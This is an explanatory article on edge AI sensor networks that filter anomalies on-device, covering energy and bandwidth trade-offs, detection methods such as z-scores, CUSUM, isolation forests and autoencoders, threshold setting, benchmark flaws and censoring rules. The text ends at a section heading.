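# Edge AI sensor networks that filter anomalies before people see them

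## What does an edge AI sensor network do, and why does it filter?

An edge AI sensor network is a group of sensors that analyse their own measurements, or send them to a small computer nearby, instead of sending everything to a distant data centre. The "edge" is the outer part of a computer network, where the measuring happens. These networks detect chainsaw noise in forests, track the temperature of electrical transformers and measure the wind on mountains. Nearly everything they record is uneventful, so a small AI model next to each sensor checks the readings and passes on only those that look abnormal. Software further up the network then sorts these reports, and a person sees the few that remain.

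Filtering saves energy, radio capacity and working hours. It also means that nobody looks at most of the data, so the network's usefulness depends heavily on how well the filters separate the readings that matter from the ones that don't.

The model has to be small to fit its hardware, which is often a microcontroller, a cheap single-chip computer that draws a few thousandths of a watt. Engineers call machine learning on such chips TinyML. In *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks*, Raghuwanshi, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 250 billion microcontrollers are in use. Only a small share of them run AI. They cite about 2 billion TinyML installations in 2022 and a projection of 11 billion for 2027.

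### From the sensor to the operator

Suppose a manufacturer has bolted 10,000 vibration sensors to its motors, pumps and fans to catch worn bearings before they seize. (The scale is realistic, since Renault analyses data from 12,000 connected machines, according to Computer Weekly.) Each sensor takes 1,000 samples a second, and each sample is a two-byte number for how hard the casing is shaking. When one bearing starts to crack, evidence of the crack must pass through four layers.

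Filtering starts in the node, which consists of a sensor, its processor, and its radio or cable. A single sample is useless, so the processor collects a second's worth or more, treats the batch as one reading and runs the model on it. Then it can delete the samples. The node may send a short summary, a warning, a snippet of the raw signal, or nothing. Some hardware discards data even earlier. *Performance Analysis of Edge and In-Sensor AI Processors* (Capogrosso, Bonazzi and Magno, 2026) describes a Sony image sensor with a built-in processor that can output a count of objects without sending the picture off the chip.

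Many nodes send their messages to a gateway, a nearby computer that passes some of them on. The gateway can compare messages from different nodes. If the readings from forty sensors along one wall all jump in the same second, a lorry has probably driven past, and the gateway can drop all forty messages. The gateways report to the control module, software that combines reports from the whole network and decides what a person sees. *Lightweight Multi-scale Hierarchical Anomaly Detection and Localization for Geospatial Big Data Applications* (Townsend, Bean and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the centre receives only conclusions and all the raw measurements stay at the edge, so the control module can't check the conclusions against the measurements.

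The person at the top is the operator, who receives alarms and is responsible for acting on them. An alert is any message that something has triggered a detector, whoever or whatever receives it. An alarm is an alert that reaches the operator because it calls for a response. Suppression is when the control module withholds an alert from the operator, even if a copy stays in storage. Operators also filter alarms by silencing them, postponing them, or checking them and deciding that nothing is wrong.

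Real networks often skip a layer or move work from one layer to another. Vuilliomenet, Jones and Wilson (2026), in *Future of Edge AI in biodiversity monitoring*, reviewed 82 studies of wildlife sensing and found that systems divide the work very differently. In one bird-monitoring system, the microphones stream all their audio over Wi-Fi and the gateway identifies the species, so the nodes filter nothing. In other systems, the node does nearly everything and sends a species name. This matters to anyone who later wants to check a decision, because no layer can restore data that a lower layer has deleted.

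### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

An anomaly is a reading or pattern that differs from what the detector has learned, or a person has defined, as normal. Detection methods range from simple averages to neural networks, but most produce an anomaly score, a number that is higher when the reading looks less normal. The detector flags only the readings that score above a threshold.

Anomalies and faults are different things. A healthy motor starting up on a freezing morning may shake in a way that is new to the detector, while a crack can grow for weeks with readings still in the normal range. The chief executive of Pano AI, a wildfire-camera company, recalled in KBIA's *AI is watching for wildfire across the drought-stricken West* (2026) that the company once detected "smoke" that turned out to be a snow blower on a mountain in Colorado.

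A detector can be wrong in two ways. The false alarm rate is the share of normal readings it flags, and the miss rate is the share of real events it doesn't flag. The table shows how a made-up detector classifies 1,000 normal readings and 20 real events at three threshold settings.

| Threshold | Normal readings flagged (of 1,000) | False alarm rate | Real events missed (of 20) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
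| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1% | 10 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 10 | 1% | 4 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 8% | 1 | 5% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 catches nine more real events but adds 79 false alarms. Because the scores of healthy and faulty machines overlap, any threshold misclassifies some readings, and moving it reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Reducing both at once requires a better detector or better sensors.

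The two percentages also have different bases. At the lowest threshold, the network flags 95% of events and 8% of normal readings, but normal readings outnumber events so heavily that four out of five flags are false. In most real networks, normal readings are far more common than in this table, so an even larger share of flags would be false.

### The cost of sending

Each of the factory's 10,000 sensors produces 2,000 bytes a second, which adds up to 20 megabytes a second, or about 1.7 terabytes a day. If each node sends only a 20-byte summary once a minute (enough for an average level, a peak, a temperature and an anomaly score), the total falls by a factor of 6,000, to 288 megabytes a day.

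Cables could carry the whole company's raw stream of 160 megabits a second with only some inconvenience. Battery-powered sensors that communicate by radio can send much less. *Energy Overhead in Sensor Nodes* (Karic, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a European configuration of LoRaWAN, a popular long-range radio system for small devices, that carries at most 5.5 kilobits a second. Its messages are 51 to 222 bytes long, and each device may transmit for at most 1% of the time. One vibration sensor needs 16 kilobits a second, so it can't send raw data this way. The 20-byte summary fits easily at the fastest setting. At the slowest setting, which has the longest range, the 20 bytes alone take 0.64 seconds to send, just over the limit of 0.6 seconds a minute, so a distant node would have to report less often.

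Energy is usually the tighter limit. Capogrosso and colleagues write that sending a bit by radio takes between nanojoules and microjoules (billionths and millionths of a joule), whereas one multiply-and-add, the basic step of a neural network, takes picojoules (trillionths). *Understanding Spike Encoding across IoT Sensing Modalities* (2026) uses a standard estimate for an older generation of chips, 0.9 picojoules for an addition and 3.7 for a multiplication. Real devices use more because this estimate leaves out the energy of fetching numbers from memory.

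In *On-Device Inference versus Wireless Streaming*, Ibrahim, Alkanat and colleagues (2025) measured how much more energy a heart-monitoring patch uses to stream data than to process it. Streaming 2,048 bytes a second over Bluetooth, almost exactly the output of one vibration sensor, took 98.9 joules a day. Running a small neural network on the patch once a second took 7.4 joules a day. That works out to about 70 nanojoules per bit sent and 23 picojoules per arithmetic operation, so sending one bit takes as much energy as about 3,000 operations. Four of the six researchers work for NXP, whose chips they tested, and the figures cover only the extra energy above idling. But the gap is wide enough that it would remain even if the results were considerably biased in NXP's favor.

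False alarms reduce the energy saved, because each one can trigger an upload. The compressed model that fits on the chip wrongly flagged about 10% of normal recordings. Ibrahim and colleagues calculated the energy use for a deliberately bad case, in which the patch makes a decision every second and uploads data after every false alarm, or nearly 9,000 times a day. The total came to about 31 joules, still less than a third of the energy that streaming uses.

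Sending a bit over longer distances takes much more energy. Karic and colleagues measured LTE-M, a mobile-phone standard for small devices, and their figures work out at about 3.6 microjoules a bit, fifty times the Bluetooth figure. But they also found that each transmission uses a lot of energy whatever its size. Sending a 20-kilobyte image took 591 microwatt-hours in all, while sending a single byte took 421, of which the byte itself accounted for less than 2. The device used nearly all the rest while waiting for the network to release the connection, which took about ten seconds on the operator they used.

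For the vibration sensor, sending the raw stream over LTE-M would use about 1.4 watt-hours a day, and sending a summary every minute would use about 0.6. The node sends 6,000 times less data but saves only a little over half the energy. The big savings come from sending less often or using a radio with less overhead. The same summaries over LoRaWAN at its fastest setting would need roughly a tenth as much energy as over LTE-M. These estimates are based on other hardware and cover only the radio, but they explain why engineers want nodes to stay silent rather than just send less data.

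A swallowable sensor for detecting bleeding in the gut shows the same effect. In *A Capsule-Sized Multi-Wavelength Wireless Optical System for Edge-AI-Based Classification of Gastrointestinal Bleeding* (2026), sending data by Bluetooth used over 50 times as much charge per minute as classifying on board and then going into standby. When the chip used a lighter sleep mode instead of standby, the ratio fell to about five. The neural network's consumption was negligible in both cases.

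The energy used for computing isn't always negligible. *Tiny Collaborative Inference for Occlusion-Robust Object Detection* (2026) describes small cameras that run an object detector and share the results over Wi-Fi. One pass of the detector takes 2.8 seconds and uses an estimated 31,700 times as much energy as sending the result. That estimate rests on nominal power values rather than measurements, but even if it is several times too high, computing still uses far more energy than sending. At the Bluetooth rate above, the energy for one pass could send roughly 400 kilobytes, which is larger than many small photographs. A node with a computationally heavy model and a low-energy, short-range radio link may therefore use less energy by sending the picture.

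### The cost of looking

Even if energy and bandwidth were unlimited and all 1.7 terabytes arrived, someone would still have to look at the data. An operator who spent one second on each vibration sensor would need two hours and 47 minutes to check them all once, and in that time every sensor would take another 10 million samples.

California's public network of fire cameras has nearly 1,300 cameras and sensor arrays and processes more than 7 million images a day, according to The Malibu Times' *AI-powered camera in Corral Canyon strengthens wildfire detection*. Reviewing them at one image a second would take 81 people working around the clock without breaks. In 2025 the cameras detected 915 fires before the public reported them, according to KBIA, or two to three a day. Few people could stay alert through hundreds of thousands of images of empty hillsides to find so few fires.

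Pano AI runs its own cameras in 17 US states. Software screens the images first, and a person reviews every alert before it goes to firefighters, who have no time for false alarms during fire season. The reviewers sort out false alarms so that firefighters don't have to, but this works only if the software has already discarded nearly everything. Too many false alarms also make people trust the true ones less.

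### Speed, lost connections and privacy

Some filters would make sense even if sending data took few resources and operators never got tired. A node that analyzes its own data doesn't have to wait for a response, and it can keep working when the connection fails. Local analysis also protects privacy, since the heart patch can keep its owner's continuous heart signal on the device and upload only the suspicious stretches. The drawback, as Karic and colleagues point out, is that the raw data is no longer available to re-examine.

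The main arguments for a station on Mt. Palomar in Southern California are speed and weak connections. SDG&E (2026), San Diego's power utility, announced it in June 2026 with the chip maker Qualcomm and the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. Strong dry winds can turn a damaged power line into a wildfire within minutes, and the same weather strains communications. A rugged computer on the mountain therefore analyses wind and other weather data on site and forecasts conditions that could affect the grid. The station can send monitoring data and predictive alerts to SDG&E's control centre over the utility's private cellular network, so it may well send a good deal of data besides alerts. The announcement doesn't specify how much data the station discards. The station is a pilot, announced without results, and the partners planned to evaluate it during the 2026 season of preventive power cuts.

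Routine use is further along in factories and power grids. Computer Weekly reports that Siemens Energy analyses temperature, vibration and torque locally and flags irregularities, so that crews can service equipment when it needs it rather than on a fixed schedule. Its newer substations process their data on site and send only the relevant part to the cloud. In safety-critical businesses, people still make the final decisions.

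Wildlife monitoring uses the widest range of arrangements. Vuilliomenet and colleagues describe a system on the Tibetan Plateau that recognises bears in thermal images and sets off a deterrent within milliseconds, without human involvement. An elephant-warning system gathers signals from infrared and ground-vibration sensors at a small central computer, which sends the alert. A detector for invasive hornets sends photographs of suspected hornets to a nearby computer, where an expert can confirm the identification. The smallest battery-powered nodes mostly can't send that much data. They send a label, a score or a position, usually without the recording that would show whether the label was right.

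## How does a sensor recognise an anomaly?

Most detectors on a node learn only from normal readings. Faults are rare, and the next one may not resemble the last, so engineers record a machine while it runs well and store a summary of those readings on the node. The node then scores each new reading by how poorly it fits the summary. The summary can be as small as two numbers or as large as a neural network with millions of parameters.

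*Anomaly detection based on Artificial Intelligence of Things* (Trilles, Hammad and Iskandaryan, 2024) distinguishes point, contextual and collective anomalies. One violent jolt is a point anomaly. A temperature of 60 degrees may be normal in a running motor, but it is a contextual anomaly in one that has been off all night. In a collective anomaly, each value is ordinary but the pattern is wrong, as when a motor shakes as hard as usual but loses its rhythm. Simple methods detect jolts well, but detecting abnormal patterns usually requires a larger model.

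### Averages and running totals

The z-score is the distance between a reading and the recent average, measured in standard deviations (the standard deviation is roughly how far readings typically lie from their average). The node keeps a sliding window of its latest readings, computes their mean m and standard deviation s, and scores a new reading x as

z = (x − m) / s

If the window has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2, a reading of 57 scores (57 − 50) / 2 = 3.5. With a threshold of 3, the node flags it. The node would also flag a reading of 43, because it ignores the score's sign.

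In *Secure and Low-Latency IoT Analytics Using an Edge-Based Streaming Architecture*, Atul, Shukla and colleagues (2026) describe a node that flags nothing until the window is full. It then scores each reading against the previous window before adding the reading and dropping the oldest one. An extreme reading therefore can't inflate the baseline for its own score, but it does inflate the baseline for the next reading. Suppose the window holds 20 readings and the 57 replaces a 50. The mean rises to 50.35 and the standard deviation to 2.54, so a second 57 scores only 2.6 and passes as normal. For the same reason, a sliding window's baseline can rise with a slow ramp, so that the node never flags it.

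*Fully Autonomous Z-Score-Based TinyML Anomaly Detection on Resource-Constrained MCUs* (Albaiz and Amsaad, 2026) avoided this on a minifridge by fixing the averages after a training period. A microcontroller measured the fridge's current, described each compressor cycle in five numbers and flagged the cycle if the five z-scores averaged more than 2.5. In two weeks it caught every fault the researchers staged and raised no false alarms. The z-scores alone missed the power cuts, because a compressor that never starts has no cycle to score. A separate rule caught them by flagging the compressor if it stayed off for about an hour.

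A worn bearing may raise vibration by only one standard deviation and keep it there. Each reading then scores about 1, and a threshold of 3 rarely trips. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up these small excesses in a running total:

S = max(0, previous S + z − k)

The allowance k is usually half the shift that engineers want to detect, and the node raises an alert when S passes a limit h. If k = 0.5 and h = 5, and the readings in the example above settle at 52, each reading adds 0.5 to S, which passes 5 at the eleventh reading. Normal readings subtract 0.5 on average, so S keeps returning to zero. The node keeps a second total to detect downward shifts.

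*Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from a statistics textbook, gives averages for noisy readings like those from real sensors. With these settings, CUSUM takes an average of 10.4 readings to catch a shift of one standard deviation, while a plain limit at three standard deviations takes 43.9. CUSUM also gives fewer false alarms, one per 465 readings instead of one per 370. The plain limit catches big jumps slightly faster, so engineers often run both.

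At one false alarm per 465 readings, a node that takes a reading each second would raise a false alarm about every eight minutes, so sensor designers set the limit higher. CUSUM suits small chips mainly because it needs little memory. In *Lightweight Change Detection for Adaptive Collective Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2026), a study of small robots, it needed 40 bytes, while another method that stores every sample needed 82 kilobytes for 600 samples.

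### Isolation forests and one-class classifiers

An isolation forest uses the fact that unusual readings are easy to separate from the rest. The training software picks a random cut-off value and splits the readings into those above and those below it, then splits each group again, and so on. If the node measures several quantities, each split also picks one of them at random. A reading far from the others ends up alone after two or three cuts, while one in the middle of the crowd takes many. The software builds dozens of these random trees and the node averages the number of cuts, h. The score is

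score = 2^(−h/c), where c = 2(ln(n − 1) + 0.577) − 2(n − 1)/n

Here n is the number of training readings and c is the typical number of cuts for a set of that size. For 200 readings c is about 9.75, so a reading that takes two cuts scores 0.87 and one that takes 9.75 scores 0.5.

*Federated Isolation Forest for Efficient Anomaly Detection on Edge IoT Systems* (Vasiljevic, Matic and Popovic, 2025) describes a forest of 25 trees, each six levels deep, sized for the Raspberry Pi Pico, a very cheap microcontroller board. Scoring a temperature takes at most 150 comparisons. The forest caught 99.8% of the anomalies and flagged fewer than 0.1% of normal readings. However, the researchers made the anomalies by drawing random values from outside the range of the original data, so two comparisons, with the highest and lowest temperatures in that data, would have caught them all.

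Researchers disagree about whether these forests suit the smallest chips. Benmachiche, Rais and Slimi (2025), in *Real-Time Machine Learning for Embedded Anomaly Detection*, call them the default choice for such chips, whereas *K-Means Based TinyML Anomaly Detection and Distributed Model Reuse* (2026) lists their memory and computing demands as a drawback. Their suitability probably depends on the chip and on where the training happens. Training Vasiljevic's forest took 153 kilobytes of memory, which fits in the Pico's 256 but not in the 96 of another common board. Training the forest elsewhere and copying the finished trees to the chip would take less of the chip's memory.

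A one-class classifier draws a boundary around the normal data and flags whatever falls outside it. The best-known type, the one-class support vector machine, defines the boundary by a subset of the training readings and compares each new reading with every reading in that subset. The boundary can take almost any shape, but the node has to store the subset. If each reading consists of 640 four-byte numbers, 500 readings take up 1.28 megabytes, which is more memory than many microcontrollers have. Benmachiche and colleagues consider the method largely impractical on such chips, although compressed versions exist.

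A less resource-intensive way is to describe the normal data by a formula. Angioli, Persson and colleagues did this in *Anomaly Detection on Resource-Constrained Devices with Reservoir Computing* (2026) for MLPerf Tiny, an industry benchmark in which the detector has to pick out faulty toy cars by their sound. They feed the sound into a ring of 64 simulated neurons with fixed connections, whose state also reflects the sound just before. From normal recordings, they compute how the 64 values vary together. The score is the Mahalanobis distance, a sort of z-score for many quantities at once. If two values always rise together, a joint rise adds little to the score, but a rise in only one adds a lot.

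### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and rebuilds the input from them. In *ArrythML*, Nagarajan and Polachan (2026) built one to detect abnormal heartbeats. Each heartbeat enters the network as 300 numbers. The first half of the network, the encoder, reduces them to 128 and then 32, and the decoder expands the 32 back to 300.

The network trains only on normal heartbeats. It starts with random weights, so its first outputs are noise. After each small batch of heartbeats, the training software compares output with input and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the difference. Nagarajan and Polachan trained their network on about 6,000 heartbeats, going through the full set 20 times. Since 32 numbers can't describe every possible signal of 300 numbers, the network comes to rely on what normal heartbeats have in common. When an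 abnormal heartbeat arrives, the decoder tends to produce something closer to a normal one, and the mismatch between output and input reveals the anomaly.

The usual score is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the inputs and outputs. As a simple example, suppose a normal burst of vibration consists of four values, a, b, c and d, in the proportions 1:2:2:1, so that its strength alone is enough to describe it. The encoder computes the strength as (a + 2b + 2c + d) / 10, and the decoder multiplies the result by 1, 2, 2 and 1.

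| Input | Compressed to | Rebuilt as | Squared errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 6, 7, 3 | 3.2 | 3.2, 6.4, 6.4, 3.2 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 7, 3, 3, 6 | 2.5 | 2.5, 5, 5, 2.5 | 20.25, 4, 4, 12.25 | 10.1 |

Both bursts contain the same four numbers, so checking their average or peak wouldn't reveal a difference. But the autoencoder's score for the second is nearly 70 times higher. Real autoencoders have far more weights, and the patterns they learn aren't simple proportions, but the scoring works the same way.

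The method fails when the network can rebuild the anomaly too. The heartbeat model detected 202 abnormal beats and missed 1,432 in the recording of one patient, whose conduction fault looks nearly normal on the single electrode channel the researchers used. A network with a narrower bottleneck rebuilds fewer anomalies, but it also rebuilds normal readings less accurately.

### Making the model fit

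Computers usually train networks with 32-bit numbers. Quantisation replaces these with 8-bit integers, which take a quarter of the space and suit simple processors. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, the software can divide the range into steps of 1/127. A weight of 0.3 becomes the integer 38, which stands for 0.2992. Each rounding error is tiny, but the thousands in a network can add up. Engineers often simulate the rounding during training so that the weights adjust to it.

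The accuracy lost to quantisation varies a lot. In *TinyML for Acoustic Anomaly Detection in IoT Sensor Networks* (2026), quantisation cut a sound detector's accuracy from 95% to 91%. Angioli and colleagues report that the AUC of the benchmark's standard autoencoder fell from 0.903 to 0.860, just above the 0.85 the benchmark requires. AUC is the probability that a random faulty recording scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Nagarajan and Polachan shrank their model from 691 to 180 kilobytes and attribute part of its lower accuracy to how small it already was, since a compact network has little spare capacity to absorb rounding errors.

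Distillation trains a small network to imitate a larger one. Engineers run the large "teacher" on a server, record its scores for many readings, and train the small "student" to produce the same scores. Only the student goes onto the node. Scores are more informative than yes-or-no labels because they also show which normal readings were close to being flagged. The student may not match the teacher on a fault unlike anything in those readings, because it wasn't trained to do so. Capogrosso and colleagues list distillation among the common compression methods, but the detectors in this section don't use it.

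The table compares memory, time and energy. Angioli and colleagues ran both of their methods on the same 84-megahertz microcontroller and estimated the energy from its data sheet.

| Detector | Input | Memory | Time per decision | Energy per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-score (Albaiz and Amsaad) | Fridge current | 3.3 KB working memory, 63 KB program | 0.02–0.04 ms | – |
| Isolation forest (Vasiljevic and colleagues) | Temperature | 153 KB during training | – | – |
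| Distance from normal (Angioli and colleagues) | Toy-car sound | 24 KB model | 0.32 ms | 24 µJ |
| 8-bit autoencoder (Angioli and colleagues) | Toy-car sound | 270 KB model | 24.5 ms | 1,828 µJ |
| 8-bit autoencoder (Nagarajan and Polachan) | Heartbeats | 180 KB model | 9 ms | – |

A new slice of sound arrives every 32 milliseconds, so the toy-car autoencoder keeps the processor busy 77% of the time and draws an average of 57 milliwatts. The distance method uses the processor 1% of the time and draws 0.75 milliwatts. Two AA batteries hold roughly 7.5 watt-hours, which would run the autoencoder for five or six days and the distance method for over a year. These battery estimates leave out the microphone, the radio and the conversion of sound into frequencies. The distance method is also slightly more accurate, with an AUC of 0.869.

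Capogrosso and colleagues write that this older generation of microcontroller cores is unsuitable for sustained AI work. That seems right for the image model they tested, which needs 336 million multiply-and-add steps per picture, but a detector that uses 1% of such a core is a clear exception.

### TinyGLASS: a detector inside an image sensor

Detecting anomalies in images takes much larger models than detecting them in vibration or sound. *TinyGLASS* (Bonazzi, Sutter and colleagues, 2026) reduces an existing detector called GLASS to fit on the IMX500, a Sony image sensor with a built-in processor. The reduced model inspects products for visible defects.

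GLASS trains on fake defects because real ones are scarce. During training, the software corrupts pictures of good products and distorts the numerical features that a standard image network extracts from them. A small second network learns to tell the intact features from the distorted ones. In use, this second network gives every patch of the picture an anomaly score. The sensor sends the map of scores to an attached Raspberry Pi computer, which turns it into one score for the whole picture.

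To save memory, the researchers replaced the image network with a smaller one, which cut the weights in use from 24.9 million to 2.9 million, and then quantised everything to 8 bits. The result takes up 5.41 of the sensor's 8 megabytes. It processes about 20 pictures a second at 4 millijoules each, an average power of 80 milliwatts.

They tested it on MVTec-AD, a public collection of product photographs in 15 categories. The original GLASS has an AUC of 99.1% for whole pictures. Nearly all the loss came from the smaller network, which lowered the AUC to 94.6%, while quantisation lowered it to 94.2%. At that level, the detector ranks a good product as more suspicious than a defective one in 5.8% of pairs, more than six times the original's 0.9%. The score for locating the defect fell further, from 98.3% to 90.9%.

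The AUC was 88.9% on the researchers' own photographs of small industrial parts, taken with a laboratory microscope. The team also photographed parts with the IMX500 but left the comparison between the two cameras for later, so the accuracy figures don't cover the sensor's pictures.

In a real factory, some defective products are likely to slip into the supposedly normal training data. In a test where 30% of the training pictures showed defects, the AUC for one category, carpets, fell from 95.6% to 88.3%, a surprisingly small drop.

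### Setting the threshold without faults

Engineers with plenty of labelled faults could try every threshold and keep the best. Vasiljevic and colleagues did that with their artificial anomalies, and Albaiz and Amsaad chose a threshold of 2.5 after comparing normal and abnormal cycles. A factory whose pumps have never failed has only normal data, so it has to set the threshold based on the false alarm rate it can accept.

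The simplest way is to score a batch of normal readings and set the threshold some distance above the average score. Nagarajan and Polachan use the mean plus one standard deviation. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 16% of normal heartbeats would exceed this threshold. A heart beats around 100,000 times a day, so the patch would flag some 16,000 normal beats daily. Three standard deviations would reduce that to about 135, but the patch would miss more events. Nagarajan and Polachan also computed the threshold from the heartbeats they had trained the network on. A network usually rebuilds familiar data better than new data, so a threshold set this way tends to be too low.

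Engineers can also set the threshold without assuming that scores follow a bell curve. They score 10,000 normal readings that were not used in training and put the threshold just below the tenth-highest score. About one normal reading in 1,000 will then exceed it. In the factory with 10,000 vibration sensors, if each sensor made a decision every second, that rate would produce 864,000 false alarms a day. Reducing this to one per sensor per day requires a rate of 1 in 86,400, and measuring a rate that low takes several hundred thousand normal readings.

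A sensor can also calculate its threshold from an assumed noise pattern. One detector in *Restoring CFAR Validity for Single-Channel IoT Sensor Streams* (2026) multiplies the 24th smallest of 32 recent noise values by 6.09 to set its threshold. The threshold therefore rises and falls with the background noise, and the detector gives one false alarm in 1,000 if the noise follows the assumed pattern.

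None of these methods measures the miss rate, which requires testing on faults. Staged faults help, but a handful doesn't prove much. The z-score on the minifridge caught one long compressor run after a change of thermostat setting and two episodes with the door open. Even if those three were a fair sample of real faults, the miss rate could still be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence. Catching ten out of ten would lower that limit to 26%.

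### Why published scores may not hold in the field

Most published scores come from public test collections, many of which are poor. *Bridging Classification and Reconstruction* (2026) lists six popular collections of sensor and server data with wrong labels, anomalies that are trivial to spot, or far more anomalies than occur in real life. Some recordings end when the machine breaks down, so a detector can score well just by flagging the end. According to *PaAno* (2026), some readings labelled as anomalies are indistinguishable from normal ones. A newer collection, TSB-AD, corrects many of these labels.

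The scoring rules have been just as bad. For years researchers used "point adjustment", which counts a whole anomaly as found if the detector flags any one reading in it. Suppose a fault lasts 300 readings and a detector flags 1% of readings at random. It has a 95% chance of hitting the fault at least once, and it then gets credit for all 300. In Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, random scores reached an F1 of 0.89 under this rule. (F1 combines the share of anomalies found with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect.)

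Lyu then tested the measures that replaced point adjustment on six collections. In a single run, random scores rarely came near those of real detectors. But researchers often run a method several times and report the best result. When Lyu took the best of 41 random attempts, one popular measure rated it within 10% of the best real detector on 98% of the series in the main collection. Measures based on AUC also failed on about 60% of the series. Measures that account for how many flags are correct did much better, but still failed on at least a quarter of the series in one collection.

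Another weakness of AUC is that it doesn't account for how rare anomalies are. In Lyu's main collection, about 0.34% of readings in a typical series are anomalous. A detector that catches 90% of these anomalies and flags 5% of normal readings has an AUC above 0.9, but only about 6 in 100 of the readings it flags are anomalies.

Easy benchmarks also hide the difference between good and bad methods. In *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues (2025) found that checking each measurement for extreme values competes with state-of-the-art deep learning on current benchmarks. The same check misses an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points, because neither of its coordinates is extreme. A neural network's good result on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a node needs the network, or that the network would find a subtle fault.

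The heartbeat detector's score depends heavily on the choice of test data. On all 95,000 test segments, the version on the chip had an F1 of 67%, and nearly half its flags were wrong. Nagarajan and Polachan then removed several patients' recordings with noise or unusual heartbeats, along with other ambiguous segments, and F1 rose to the 79% in their summary. They give reasons for each exclusion, and some of the labels may be wrong. But a patch sold to the public would have to work on patients with unusual hearts too. Most of the remaining test patients had also contributed heartbeats to the training data, so the score is weak evidence of how well the detector would work on a new wearer.

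The chips in these tests often didn't process live signals either. The heartbeat detector read its input from a memory card, and the toy-car detectors received sound that a computer had already converted into frequencies. The minifridge detector did use a live sensor for two weeks, but on only one fridge.

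## When does a sensor stay silent, report or act on its own?

After scoring a reading, a node can delete it, store it locally, send a short summary or send the raw signal. It can also pass the reading to a larger model elsewhere, or act by stopping a motor, closing a valve or measuring more often. Engineers write the rule for this choice in advance, and it usually combines several options.

*What are the different operating modes of the tsunameters?*, from the US ocean and weather agency NOAA, describes when its tsunami sensors report their measurements. A pressure recorder on the seafloor takes a measurement every 15 seconds and normally sends only four of each hour's 240 to a buoy on the surface. A program on the recorder predicts the water level. If the measured level differs from the prediction by more than a set amount, usually 30 millimetres, the recorder switches to event mode. It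 then sends 15-second values for a few minutes, followed by one-minute averages, and returns to normal reporting after about four hours if nothing else happens.

### Sending only the informative readings

Censoring is a rule under which a node sends only its most informative readings and otherwise stays silent. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Quickest Change Detection with a Censoring Sensor in the Minimax Setting*, credit the idea to a 1996 paper by Rago, Willett and Bar-Shalom. The measure of how informative a reading is, is its likelihood ratio:

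L = (probability of the reading if there is a fault) / (probability of the reading if all is normal)

A reading with a ratio of 1 is equally likely with or without a fault, so it doesn't help tell whether there is one. A ratio of 90 is strong evidence of a fault, and a ratio of 1/90 is equally strong evidence against one.

He and Varshney (2015), in *Fusing Censored Dependent Data for Distributed Detection*, set out the standard problem. Engineers cap the share of readings that a node may send under normal conditions, which prevail nearly all the time. They then look for the rule that detects the most faults for a given false alarm rate. If the nodes' readings are independent, the best rule is to stay silent when L falls inside one single interval and to send everything above or below it. (Independent here means that the random noise in one node's reading gives no clue to the noise in another's.)

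The result makes the search easy because once engineers choose one end of the interval, the cap determines the other. Ren and colleagues' program found the best intervals for ten different caps in a total of about 0.11 seconds.

If a node's normal readings follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a fault shifts the mean to 3, the likelihood ratio for a reading x is e^(3x − 4.5). The ratio is 0.01 for a reading of 0, 1 for 1.5 and 90 for 3. If the node may send 1% of normal readings, it should send everything above 2.33, where the ratio is about 12. It then sends 75% of faulty readings and misses those that noise pulls more than 0.67 below the mean of 3.

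| Normal readings sent | Threshold | Faulty readings sent | Chance of sending at least one of three faulty readings | Messages a day from a healthy node at one reading a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 75% | 98% | 864 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 46% | 85% | 86 |

Cutting the cap tenfold raises the threshold only to 3.09, but that is just above the average faulty reading, so the node now misses more than half of faulty readings.

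In this example the silent interval starts at zero, so the node does not send even its most normal-looking readings. With a much looser cap it should send some of them, because they help rule out a fault. *Censored Truncated Sequential Spectrum Sensing for Cognitive Radio Networks* (Maleki and Leus, 2011) describes a case where such messages are always wasted. The nodes are radios that listen for a licensed transmitter so they can use its frequency when it is off. The control module concludes that the transmitter is on if any radio reports it and off if none does. If each radio listens for a fixed time, reporting an empty channel uses energy without changing that conclusion.

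### What repeated readings recover

Most faults last longer than one reading, so a sensor with a 25% miss rate per reading usually has more than one chance to detect them. If the fault persists and the noise is independent between readings, the chance of missing it falls to 6% after two readings and 1.6% after three.

Repeated readings don't help with an event that is over within one reading, and they help much less when the same error affects every reading. If a loose sensor always reads 2 too low, readings during a fault average 1 instead of 3, and the node sends only 9% of them. The chance that it sends at least one of three readings is 25%, compared with 98% for a properly attached sensor. The chance is also 25% when a properly attached sensor measures a weak fault that shifts the mean only to 1.

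The control module can add up evidence of a weak, lasting fault with a CUSUM test, the running total described earlier, even though it receives only some of the readings. Ren and colleagues do this by counting silence as an observation. Suppose a fault raises the mean by one standard deviation and the node is allowed to send 10% of normal readings. The node is then silent 90% of the time without a fault and 61% of the time with one. Each silence lowers the odds of a fault by about a third, and each message at least doubles them.

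In the simulation, false alarms occurred about once in 6,500 readings. With the 10% cap, the node sends a tenth as much while all is normal, and detection took only about five readings longer than with no cap. That is roughly a third longer, since the uncapped test needs about 14 readings by a standard approximation. Sending a random 10% did considerably worse. So did a method that saves energy by pausing measurements after reassuring results, because a fault can begin during a pause.

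These calculations require a description of the fault, but most detectors on real nodes are trained only on normal data. Engineers can use the anomaly score in place of the likelihood ratio, but the rule then works only as well as the score approximates that ratio.

### When nodes share the same noise

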